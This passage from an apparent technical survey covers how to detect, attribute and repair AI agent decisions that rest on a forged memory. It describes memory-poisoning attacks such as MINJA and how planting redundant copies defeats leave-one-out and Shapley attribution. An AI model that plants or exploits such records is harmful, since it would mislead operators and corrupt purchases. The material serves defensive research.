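- D1 = 1 × (0 + 1) = 1
- D2 = 1 × 1 = 1
- D3 = 0

The order and the rejection of Southgate keep their support, and the waived inspection loses it.

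Green and colleagues show why a plain list of contributors is not enough. In their example, two rows in a query's result both draw on the input rows *r* and *s*, so their lists are identical, but their polynomials are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If *r* turns out to be untrustworthy, setting it to 0 eliminates the first row and leaves the second with 2*s*². Similarly, a tracker that records only a plain list of D1's grounds cannot show whether D1 still has support once one of them is removed.

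The same polynomial can be evaluated with true and false values to show whether a decision has any support, or with ordinary numbers to count the ways of deriving it. D1 has two derivations before the forgery is discovered and one afterwards, so an operator might want to query the registry again before the shipment leaves. In a talk on the method, Green and colleagues said they studied provenance because of trust conditions and the knock-on effects of deletions in a system for sharing data between databases.

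Neither the polynomials nor de Kleer's basic labels can express "unless", because the polynomials have no subtraction and the basic labels do not allow negated statements. A rule that a failed audit overrides the registry therefore needs either an extension or something like Doyle's outlists.

### How quickly the sets multiply

With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and a label can contain a large share of them. Suppose company policy lists 20 requirements for approving a supplier, and the agent has two independent records for each. Any choice of one record per requirement is a minimal sufficient set, so with these 40 beliefs the label for the approval contains 2²⁰ sets, or just over a million.

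Provan (1988), in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, proves that the number of minimal supports grows exponentially for almost all logical expressions. One of his examples is parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of *n* switches are on. About 4*n* rules can describe it, but it has 2ⁿ⁻¹ minimal supports.

De Kleer was more optimistic. He said his system was practical with 1,000 assumptions, because most combinations of assumptions in real problems are contradictory and small contradictory sets rule out many larger ones. That argument probably doesn't help the purchasing agent much, since two records that both show a requirement has been met don't contradict each other. But Provan's theorem concerns logical expressions in general, and an agent's reasons for a single decision are likely to be simpler than most of those. Labels did grow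 large enough to cause trouble in practice, and DeCoste (1991) designed a version of the system that compresses a whole label into one assumption.

An operator who wants to know only whether a decision has *any* support left can avoid the problem. Provan points out that answering this question takes time proportional to the size of the record, and that a system like Doyle's can update its labels equally fast. In the example with 20 requirements, the system has to check 41 justifications, one for each record and one for the approval. The bracketed polynomial is also short, with 20 brackets of two beliefs each, and becomes huge only if it is multiplied out. A tracker should therefore store the justifications and rerun the labelling whenever a belief fails. Full labels are worth computing for a few important decisions, when an operator wants to know in advance which combinations of forged records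 would leave those decisions without support.

### Warrant is not a record of reasoning

These methods show whether a decision is still *warranted*, meaning that the remaining beliefs are enough to justify it. They don't show whether the agent relied on those beliefs. In later work, Doyle describes such systems as reconstructing information "derivable" from what they are given. If the record contains both justifications, D1 has the label {b1, b2}, {b2, b5} whether the agent read the audit, the registry entry or both.

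The record therefore has to include rules that the agent may never have stated. The rule "either an audit or a registry entry is enough" comes from purchasing policy and often will not appear in the agent's output. If nobody has supplied the rule, it is safest to assume that every cited belief was necessary. The operator would then reopen both D1 and D3, as with simple reachability.

False links in Tether's record only caused extra checks because Tether treats every link as a requirement. A false alternative is more dangerous. If a low price is wrongly recorded as enough to approve a supplier, D1 appears to survive even when the audit and the registry entry are both forged. Leaving out a true alternative only causes an unnecessary review. An attacker who can write to the record also has more to gain from adding an alternative than from adding a requirement. A model can suggest alternatives,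 but a person should approve them for any decision where a mistake would be serious.

### Tracing through conversations and notes

Doyle's and de Kleer's systems worked on formal statements supplied by another program. Recent systems apply the same ideas to ordinary language, though the two described here leave out the test for independent support.

He and colleagues use a language model to sort each turn of a conversation into one or more of eight operations, such as making an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. A conventional program then updates a map of what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. Before the assistant makes its next statement, the program looks up the matching claim in the map and traces everything that claim rests on. The statement passes only if the map contains a matching claim and nothing in that chain has been weakened or abandoned.

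In one of He and colleagues' test conversations, a team chooses a design for a shared document editor based on three assumptions, one of which is later reversed. The program has to flag that choice but not a separate decision about access rights. It would likewise flag D3 but not D2. If D1's chain contained both the audit and the registry entry, the program would flag D1 too. He and colleagues say their method flags exactly the conclusions that lose support, but this is true only when every recorded ground is necessary. The agent could avoid the flag on D1 by restating the approval based on the registry entry alone, because a restated claim enters the map as a new item with its own links.

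How well this works depends on the model that reads the conversation. On a benchmark of explicit edits to a set of premises, GPT-4o registered 4,355 of the 4,361 removals that mattered. A scripted debugging conversation between three engineers was harder. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of turns, but in only 30% of the turns where the status of a claim or the team's awareness of a possibility changed. A tracker most needs to get those turns right. However, the conversation had only four of them, and newer models would probably do better.

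In long open-ended conversations, the map improved answers only when a relevant premise changed later in the conversation. In those cases, answers scored an average of 0.249 across five models with the map and 0.202 with ordinary retrieval. When no relevant premise changed, they scored 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with ordinary retrieval.

*PACMI* presents its system as a truth maintenance system for an agent's memory, in the line of Doyle and de Kleer. It replaces the labels *in* and *out* with four states:

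| State | Meaning | Change to the memory's score in searches about the present |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The memory can support current decisions | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | It depends on something that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | It is kept mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

When new evidence arrives, a language model selects the memories that the evidence directly replaces, and the program marks them as superseded. The program then follows the links outward from those memories, marking the claims they support as needing verification and the decisions that used them as historical. If two paths give a memory different states, the program keeps the state that is lower in the table.

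In the Northfield case, the program would mark b1 as superseded, the approval note as needing verification, and both D1 and D3 as historical. The support from b5 would make no difference, because the program follows only paths that start from the replaced memory. The states only adjust a memory's place in the search results, so the agent could still retrieve the waiver note and act on it.

The test of PACMI used 100 cases, each with a chain of three dependent memories, three unaffected ones and three questions. The system made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of that advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. With that step but without propagation along the links, the system made 11 errors. A difference at least as large as that between 3 and 11 errors would arise about 6% of the time even if propagation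 had no effect (*p* = 0.057), so the test does not establish that propagation improved the answers.

The effect may have been small because the model could often work out the consequences for itself. Each case had only six older memories, and the system retrieved five entries for each question, which included the new evidence 98.7% of the time. With thousands of memories, the model might not see the new evidence at all, but the experiment did not test this. The correct states followed automatically from the annotated links, so perfect scores for assigning states show only that the program followed its rules. No case contained a downstream memory that should have survived, so the test could not detect the mistake that PACMI would make with D1.

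Keeping the old records had a clearer benefit. Without them, accuracy on questions about the past fell from 100% to 36%. An operator investigating the forgery will need to ask such questions, for example why the agent waived the inspection in March.

### When nobody has named the bad belief

A trace has to start from a particular belief, but the news that undermines that belief may not mention it. Suppose nobody reports the forgery, but the agent reads that the firm named on the audit report closed two years before the report's date. The record doesn't link that news to b1, so a person or a program has to notice the connection.

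Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, address this problem for an agent that leaves a team and returns after the work has moved on. In their example, a changed destination makes a saved train recommendation useless, although no later message mentions the train. Their system looks for such connections in two stages. A broad scan proposes recent events that might have changed something a memory depends on. A model then checks each proposed pair of memory and event to decide whether the event undermines the agent's intended use of the memory. The scan can tolerate false alarms because the second stage can reject them, but no later step recovers a connection that the scan misses.

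Xiong and colleagues tested TRACE on the part of the STALE benchmark where changes are only implied. With a Qwen model, TRACE scored 52.3% overall, compared with 26.5% without the two-stage search. It scored 54.4% with a DeepSeek model and 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler methods when updates stated outright what they replaced, so an operator could reserve the search for updates that don't state this.

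Searching earlier can find more. On a smaller set of the same questions, CUPMem, which works out the consequences of each update as it stores it, scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9% but used about four times as many tokens. TRACE's score fell from 73.3% in the group with the shortest absences to 43.3% in the group with the longest, while its token use roughly doubled. A purchasing agent that handles orders over many months would therefore do better to check important news against its beliefs when the news arrives. If the check points to b1, the operator can verify that the audit is forged and trace forward from there.

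## Testing by replay whether the belief changed the decision

The dependency record shows that D3 has no support left without b1. It doesn't show whether the agent would have skipped the inspection anyway, perhaps because of the six-week deadline. To find out whether b1 changed D3, the operator has to run the decision again without b1.

### Running D3 again

A replay of D3 has five steps:

1. Restore the prompt, files and tools that the agent had just before the decision.
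2. Run the decision several times with nothing changed, and count how often the agent skips the inspection.
3. Remove b1 and everything the agent derived from it, such as the note "approved on audit". Run the decision the same number of times.
4. To test correction as well, put the true statement where b1 was and run the decision again.
5. Compare the counts.

Step 2 is needed because the original decision was only one run. The operator should also decide in advance what rule to use for counting a waiver. A program can check whether each run ends with an inspection on the calendar. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) prefers such rules to a judge model, which adds its own errors.

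The replay should start at the decision, not at the beginning of the task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that rerunning a whole task is resource-intensive and hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Shah notes that rerunning from an early step also redoes every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to have changed the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a fresh run still makes a significant difference. For D3, that could be a plan written two steps before the agent confirmed the delivery without an inspection.

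### What has to stay the same

| Hold fixed | How | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved memories | Reuse the logged text in the same order | Another record enters the prompt |
| Tool results | Return the recorded results | A quote or registry entry has changed since March |
| Model | Use the same version, instructions and settings | The test measures a different model |
| Files and clock | Restore a snapshot | The six-week deadline has already passed |
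| Random numbers | Restore the position in the random sequence | A simulated tool fails at different moments |

The last row is easy to overlook, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved snapshots of 24 states of a test environment where tool calls failed at random, then continued from each one with a fixed script instead of a model. When 5% of calls failed, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states, and when 20% failed, they differed in 20. The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its random number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference.

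Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every replay study to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. Their test didn't include a language model, so it doesn't show whether such differences would change a model's decisions.

An operator using a provider's hosted model may be unable to repeat a run exactly. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding depends on how many requests the provider processes together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeated its runs exactly. With a hosted model, the operator has to compare how often each decision occurs across repeated runs.

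The log has no result for a tool call the agent didn't make in the original run. Without b1, for example, the agent might try to book an inspector for the first time. The operator can supply a simulated tool or stop the run once the agent has decided. Connecting the replay to the real tools is dangerous, because replaying D1 could place a second order. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Wang and colleagues, who use replay to generate corrected answers, require tools that can be reset.

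The belief may also have changed the world before the decision. Suppose b1 had already led the agent to cancel the inspection bay at the warehouse. If the operator removes b1 from the prompt but leaves the bay cancelled, the replay measures only the effect of having b1 in the prompt at the last step. To measure the full effect of b1, the operator has to start the replay before the cancellation.

Deleting b1 also shortens the prompt, so a useful control is to replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length. The label giving a statement's source matters too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical false claims between a model's own reasoning and text attributed to a user, tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. A corrected version of b1 should therefore keep the original's position and label.

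### When another record takes the place of b1

Suppose the agent retrieves the five memories that best match its task. If the operator deletes b1 from the store and lets the agent search again, the sixth-best match takes its place. If that memory comes from the same web page and praises Northfield's safety record, the agent may skip the inspection again.

Replaying the decision with retrieval frozen tests whether b1 mattered in the prompt the agent actually had, while rerunning retrieval tests whether deleting b1 would change what the agent does from now on. An operator investigating a forgery needs both results. If the waiver disappears only when retrieval is frozen, the record that replaced b1 is the next one to check. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) repeats this search in a loop, retrieving texts, identifying the poisoned ones and retrieving again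 until none remain among the top results.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent skips the inspection in 90% of runs with b1 and 20% of runs without it. If the operator tried only one run without b1, there would be a one in five chance that the agent still skipped the inspection, making it look as if b1 had no effect. With 20 runs in each condition, the operator would expect the agent to skip the inspection about 18 times with b1 and 4 times without it. The estimated difference would be 70 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48 to 92.

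Smaller effects need many more runs. If the decision occurs at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the two arms, the number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rate with b1 | Rate without b1 | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20 is more than enough |
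| 70% | 50% | About 90 |
| 55% | 45% | About 390 |

A test with 20 runs per arm would miss the difference between 55% and 45% at least nine times in ten. Finding no significant difference therefore makes a large effect of b1 unlikely, but doesn't rule out a small one.

Testing many beliefs makes false alarms more likely. Removing each of the five beliefs from each of the three decisions makes 15 comparisons. If none of the beliefs had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The full set would also take 360 runs, because each decision needs 20 unchanged runs and 20 for each belief removed. An operator who already suspects b1 should test only b1.

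### Why old logs cannot replace new runs

Comparing past decisions made with and without b1 in view would take less work than replay, but it is impossible with the Northfield log because all five beliefs were in view each time. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that a longer log may not help. Suppose each memory adds some amount to the agent's chance of success, and the agent always retrieves *k* memories. Raising every memory's contribution by *s* and lowering the starting chance by *ks* leaves every prediction the same, so no number of logged episodes can determine the contributions.

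Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found that none could determine the value of any memory. It helps to vary the number of memories retrieved and to deliberately include relevant ones that the agent has rarely used. On one set of questions with a shared store, these changes raised the proportion of memories with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. An operator has to make the changes before anything goes wrong, and even then they show how useful b1 is on average, not whether it affected D3.

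### Searching the memory store with MemAudit

So far the operator has known which belief to test. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from harmful behaviour and look for the memories responsible. Their system removes each memory that the agent retrieved, replays the event, and scores the memory's influence as

influence(*m*) = *h*(*q*, *y*) − *h*(*q*, *f*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *M* without *m*)))

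Here *q* is the request and *y* is the agent's harmful output. *M* is the memory store, *R* retrieves memories from it, and *f* is the agent's new output. The harm score *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. A memory *m* scores 1 if the harm disappears when *m* is removed.

The formula compares one past output with one new output, so chance can affect the score. If an agent gives the harmful answer in 70% of runs, removing an irrelevant memory would still be followed by a harmless answer in 30% of replays, and in those replays the memory would score 1. MemAudit adds up the scores over many harmful events, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

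MemAudit also builds a consistency graph that links memories with similar meanings, and it uses a language model to find contradictions between them. A memory that contradicts its neighbours gets a high anomaly score. MemAudit weights the influence score at 0.6 and the anomaly score at 0.4, then removes the memories with the highest combined scores.

Tan and colleagues tested this on an attack called MINJA, which plants records through ordinary conversation with the agent. In the question-answering test, the planted records contained an instruction to change the letter of the agent's answer whenever a question contained the word "food". In the shopping test, they steered toothbrush buyers to one brand. Planted records made up 20% of the stored records in the question-answering test and 15% in the shopping test.

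| Test and model | Attack success before | Replay alone | Graph alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

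Deleting the same number of memories at random left GPT-4o's rate on questions at 74%, so the ranking matters. But the near-perfect results depend on the weight of 0.6. At the three other weights tested (0.2, 0.4 and 0.8), 19% to 43% of attacks still succeeded. An operator would have to pick the right weight without knowing which records were planted.

The harm score was also written for the known attack. On questions, it counts an answer as harmful if the letter is E, F, G or H, the letters the attack produces. In the shopping test, it counts harm only if the agent buys the attacker's product. These rules include the attacker's objectives, although Tan and colleagues say their auditor has no access to them. The purchasing agent's operator could write a similar rule for D3 because they have already noticed the missing inspection, but they couldn't write one for an attack that nobody has recognised.

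### Why a second copy hides the first

MemAudit stops working when planted records reach about a quarter of the store. When they made up 25% of the store in the question test, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with GPT-4o, 40% with GPT-4o-mini and 70% with DeepSeek. At 24% in the shopping test, attacks succeeded 80% to 87% of the time. At 20% in the question test, the table of results by contamination level lists a success rate of 0% for all three models, but the main results list 10% for DeepSeek.

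Overdetermination explains much of the collapse. For example, the attacker might plant b1 twice, as "Northfield passed its safety audit" and "Auditors cleared Northfield on safety", and the agent might retrieve both.

| Records removed | Inspection skipped | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | |
| First copy | 90% | 0 points |
| Second copy | 90% | 0 points |
| Both | 20% | −70 points |

Each copy scores zero because the other remains when it is removed. The graph also becomes less effective, since planted records that agree with one another no longer look out of place, as Tan and colleagues note.

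Overdetermination doesn't fully explain why the failure is so abrupt. If an agent drew five memories at random, the chance of drawing at least two planted ones would rise only from 26% to 37% as planted memories grew from 20% to 25% of the store. MINJA's records are designed to match particular requests, so the real chances are higher, but we would still expect a more gradual decline.

Copies can also occur without an attacker. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long documents that repeat facts, such as when a sentence restates a figure from a chart. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had such a copy outside the location marked as the source, and for financial reports the share was about half. When a copy was available, hiding the marked source left 76% to 94% of correct answers still correct, but hiding every known copy left only 20% to 53%.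 For 41% to 56% of the answers, removing one location would have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. These percentages come from 25 to 32 answers for each of four models.

Hiding copies still cannot show which one the model read. Only a record of reliance can do that.

### Removing records in groups

If the operator suspects a web page, the simplest remedy is to remove everything that came from it in one step. This takes only one comparison, no matter how many copies of the belief the page contains.

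An attacker may spread copies over several sources, so the operator may have to group records by what they state. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write the fact in one sentence, search for other passages that might state it and check each one. Hiding the passages found this way had 78% of the effect of hiding every known copy. The search found only about 55% of the pages containing copies, so it could miss an attacker's better-disguised copies.

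A broader search catches more copies but also removes sound evidence. Hiding every passage that contained the same key words or numbers worked at least as well against copies, but hid three times as much text. If the operator removes too much, D3 may change because the agent has lost something it legitimately needed. The operator can check for this by removing an equal amount of unrelated text and seeing whether D3 still changes. In the same study, hiding random text changed 4% to 10% of answers.

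When no particular belief is suspected, the number of groups to test grows quickly with the number of beliefs. Ten beliefs form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,024 subsets in all. At 20 runs each, testing every pair takes 900 runs and testing every subset takes 20,480. Testing only pairs would also miss a belief that an attacker planted three times, because removing two copies leaves the third in place.

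### Sharing the blame with Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among those who produced it. To calculate it for b1, the operator starts with no beliefs, adds them one at a time, and notes how much the waiver rate changes when b1 is added. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of adding the beliefs.

In the example with two copies, whichever copy comes first raises the rate from 20% to 90%, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets (70 + 0) / 2 = 35 points. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that two interchangeable harmful memories each score zero when removed alone but split the harm equally under Shapley values.

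Removing one belief at a time makes the opposite mistake, overcounting, when a decision needs two beliefs together. Suppose the agent turns down Southgate in 90% of runs when it has both b3 and b4, and never otherwise. Removing either belief lowers the rate by 90 points, so the two effects add up to 180 points. Shapley values give each belief 45 points. Shah checked this split in a simulation where a failure required two steps to go wrong. The steps received 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91.

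MeClear freezes the five memories an agent retrieved for a question, estimates their Shapley values from 16 random orders, and hides the most harmful ones until the agent answers correctly. Yang and colleagues planted false memories in 745 cases. When there was one false memory, removing memories one at a time restored the correct answer in 87.2% of cases, and MeClear restored it in 89.6%. In the 285 cases with two redundant false memories, the figures were 6.3% and 68.4%. MeClear requires knowing the correct answer, so it is a method for investigating known failures.

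Shapley values are also easier to evade with more copies, because *r* interchangeable copies each get 1/*r* of the blame. MeClear treats a memory as harmful only if its value is worse than −0.05. In the Northfield case the total effect is 0.70, so 14 copies would each get 0.05 of the blame and none would be flagged. An agent that retrieves five memories could not see all 14 at once, but one with a longer prompt could. So the operator should add up the scores of records that make the same claim.

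Sampling orders reduces the number of subsets to test. With ten beliefs, 16 orders involve at most 146 different subsets, compared with 1,024 for an exact calculation. *TracLLM* (2025) warns that the estimates are poor with few orders and take a lot of computation with many, especially for long prompts. Storing the result for each subset avoids repeated runs, and *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that this preserves the main fairness properties, including equal credit for interchangeable inputs. A sliding-window version that takes less computation does not preserve that property, so it could credit one copy of b1 with the decision and not the other. Shah advises against storing results when the agent behaves randomly, because reusing one noisy result makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

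### Looking for a small set that is enough

An operator can also test which beliefs are enough to produce the decision, rather than which ones it needs. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, tried this on small models trained to look up stored facts. When the context contained several copies of a fact, hiding any one of them changed nothing, but keeping one record at a time and hiding the rest found every copy. For D3, the agent would skip the inspection if given either copy of b1 alone, but usually not if given any other belief alone. Ten beliefs need only ten such tests.

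This doesn't work for D1, which needs the price as well as evidence of approval. *TracLLM* describes the same problem with texts that support an answer only when combined. Allchin also found that a model sometimes copied the only value left in view, so a single record could appear sufficient when the answer depended on a chain of records.

For a decision like D1, the operator can start with the full prompt and remove beliefs one by one, putting back any whose removal stops the order. This takes one test per belief and ends with a set from which nothing more can be removed, though a different, smaller set may also be sufficient. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) calls the smallest sufficient set the minimal core. It treats the effect of deleting a single item as a measure only of the support that no other item provides.

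The result can depend on which beliefs the operator removes first. If the operator removes b5 before b1, the search may end with b1 and b2, and the purchase will appear to rest on the forgery. Removing every suspect record first avoids this. If the agent still buys from Northfield with only b2 and b5 left, those two beliefs are enough for the purchase.

### Cutting the number of runs

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by testing a random sample of subsets. They train a set of decision trees to predict the model's output from which inputs were present, then use the trees to find inputs that matter together or duplicate each other. This takes about a tenth as many runs as their earlier method, SPEX. They tested it with 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* subsets, where *n* is the number of inputs. For ten beliefs, that is 66 to 266 subsets.

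| Method, with ten beliefs | Different prompts to test | Finds two copies of b1? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 11 | No |
| Remove one suspect group | 2 | Yes, if the group contains both |
| Keep one at a time | 11 | Yes, if either is enough alone |
| Remove every pair | 46 | Yes, but would miss three copies |
| Shapley values from 16 orders | Up to 146 | Yes, with the blame split |
| ProxySPEX | 66 to 266 | Usually |
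| Test every subset | 1,024 | Yes |

All these counts have to be multiplied by the number of runs per prompt. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, ProxySPEX restored the correct answer in 5 percentage points fewer cases than MeClear, but it identified exactly the planted memories more often (54.2% of cases against 47.0%). With only five memories there are 32 subsets, so an operator could test every subset.

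*MemTrial* (2026) uses a design from industrial experiments that tests four factors with 8 of the 16 possible combinations. Each factor is present in half of the 8, and its effect is the difference between the average results with and without it. Two copies of b1 would each score 35 points, as with Shapley values. Because it skips half the combinations, the design cannot separate a factor's own effect from a joint effect of the other three.

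The newest method, from *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), is designed for long prompts. It estimates the effect of removing each part of a prompt, and the number of model calls it needs depends on the accuracy required, not on the prompt's length. It needs access to the model's gradients, and its guarantee assumes that the output changes smoothly as parts of the prompt are faded out. The paper tests it on a small Llama model. The method still estimates the effect of removing one part at a time, so two copies of b1 would both score close to zero unless the operator had already grouped them as one part.

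*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids almost all reruns. A judge model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. *MaxShapley* then calculates Shapley values directly from these scores. Like other judge scores, these values measure how well a source supports the answer, not whether the source influenced it. An operator could use them to choose which groups of records to remove first when testing by replay.

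## Blocking and repairing decisions that relied on a corrupted belief

Once replay has shown that b1 changed D3, software can still stop the agent from accepting the goods uninspected if Northfield's first delivery hasn't arrived. Otherwise, the operator can only repair the consequences. With a dependency record, a program can look up the beliefs an action rests on before the agent takes it, and refuse the action if they are not yet trusted. The program can also use the record to find what the agent derived from a belief that was later retracted.

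### From a draft to a belief the agent may act on

Most agent memory treats a statement as true once the agent saves it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates saving a statement from accepting it as a belief. Its software, also called MemTX, borrows the database transaction, a group of changes that the system checks before making them final. A record starts as raw, becomes tentative when the agent drafts it, and can then advance to validated, committed and action-safe. It can also be quarantined if it fails a check, superseded if a newer value replaces it, or revoked.

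To become committed, a draft has to pass four checks in order:

1. The writer's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source has an authority score of at least 0.9.
2. The current time is within the period for which the record is valid.
3. The record doesn't lose to another value for the same fact. If a rival was committed after the transaction began, the draft fails as out of date. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
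4. Nothing the record derives from is awaiting revocation.

The forged b1 could pass all four. An agent that had just read a convincing audit report would probably state high confidence, and its memory held no conflicting claim about Northfield's audit. MemTX protects mainly against unfinished, outdated and contradicted beliefs, so a forgery that contradicts nothing can still be committed.

### The gate on irreversible actions

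MemTX divides an agent's tools into reversible and irreversible ones, and checks a gate before each irreversible call. The weak form of the gate blocks the call while any tentative record is pending that the transaction couldn't see when it opened. The strong form applies only to transactions the operator has marked as having effects outside the system. It also requires that at least one of the records the transaction could see when it opened be action-safe.

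Neither rule checks which beliefs the particular action rests on. As written, the weak rule could let an unfinished note about office chairs hold up the Northfield order. An action-safe b4, the deadline, would satisfy the strong rule even if the agent were about to act on b1. In a scripted test, Li and colleagues confirmed that unrelated records can satisfy the strong rule.

D3 might never reach the gate, because MemTX doesn't gate reversible tools and an operator would probably list the calendar tool as reversible. Removing an inspection from the calendar is easy to reverse on the day the agent does it, but the waiver becomes irreversible when the warehouse accepts the goods. MemTX gives each tool a fixed label and cannot represent that change, so the purchasing agent would need a second gate on accepting deliveries.

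PlanFence, a system from Chen and colleagues, checks the basis for a particular action by comparing the plan's recorded inputs with their current versions. If an input has changed, the agent may replan once, and PlanFence blocks the action if the new plan also fails the check. In one simulation, two relevant changes arrived every second while replanning took two seconds, and PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. When changes arrived at the same rate but were irrelevant to the plan, all 30 went ahead. An input can still change between the check and the action, which happened once in the live runs.

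PlanFence would not have stopped D3 either, because nobody had corrected b1 and it was still at version 1. A better gate for the purchasing agent would combine the two ideas and require the beliefs that an action itself rests on to be both current and vetted. Using the sufficient sets from de Kleer's labels, it could allow the order based on b2 and b5 while b1 was still suspect.

### How MemTX performed

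Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases in which agents share a memory and can take actions such as issuing refunds. Sixty contain a trap, such as a polluted tool result or an outdated write that arrives late. The other 30 are legitimate tasks, so a system that blocked everything would score badly. A harder set of 56 cases combines several problems. They compared MemTX with five published methods, which they reimplemented, and with versions of three of those methods that had one MemTX feature added.

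| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best alternative | 56 harder cases: MemTX | 56 harder cases: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

The difference on GPT-5.5 in the first set is not statistically significant. In a separate test of 24 refund episodes, agents using MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, whichever model they ran on, while agents using the alternatives did so in 12.5% to 50% of episodes. Li and colleagues designed the harder cases so that each family of traps depends on a particular part of MemTX, which favours a system that has all the parts. The results are good evidence that each part stops the failure it was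 built for, but they don't show how often those failures occur in ordinary use.

The main runs used only the weak gate. Li and colleagues also tried turning on the strong gate for every transaction. This made little difference on the four stronger models when the memory already held action-safe records. Without such records, agents completed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases, because the gate hid every record that had not finished the process.

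Two of the failures bear directly on dependency records. Every method, with every model, failed all the cases in which the agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. With GPT-5.5, the agent had copied the content without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to inspect. In the other failure, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated write, but the agent tried again in a new transaction. The newer value had been stored before this transaction began, so the retry no longer counted as late, and the outcome depended on the authority of the sources. If Southgate had cut its delivery time to four weeks, an old document listing nine weeks could get back into memory this way.

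### What the machine check covers

Li and colleagues also had a program search for any sequence of operations that would make MemTX break its rules. One rule is that an irreversible call goes ahead only when the gate's conditions hold. Another is that after a retraction, nothing derived from the retracted record stays active, and every affected action has an entry in the repair log. The program examined every state with up to four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps, using two of the four risk levels and two of the six record types. It found no violations in 5,530,160 states. Ten thousand random runs using all the levels and types also produced none.

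The checking exposed a bug in which cancelling a transaction failed to trigger some repairs. But it doesn't cover larger stores, and it tests whether the code follows the rules, not whether the rules are good. For example, an action that rests on b1 while b4 is action-safe obeys the strong rule, so the program counts it as correct.

### Retracting b1

When the operator revokes b1, MemTX follows the recorded links forward and treats each item according to its type.

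| Item derived from b1 | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Belief, such as the approval note or the waiver note | Revokes it |
| Summary, profile or shared copy | Quarantines it until the agent rebuilds it from the remaining sources |
| Action with a reversible tool | Logs that somebody must compensate for it |
| Action with an irreversible tool | Logs it as an effect that has already escaped |

MemTX doesn't test for independent support, so it revokes the approval note even though b5 still supports it, and lists D1 alongside D3 as an action that needs attention. It logs compensations but doesn't carry them out, and an operator who carried out every one would cancel a sound order. MemTX also repairs only what the record connects to b1, so it would leave the waiver note active if the agent had saved the note without linking it to D3.

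*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the order of repair. The system first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, so the agent can't act on the waiver note during the repair. It then builds replacements and puts each one into use only if it passes validation and everything it relies on has also been repaired. Tether, described by Wang and colleagues, withdraws verdicts when the agent reads them, which gives similar protection without a separate repair stage.

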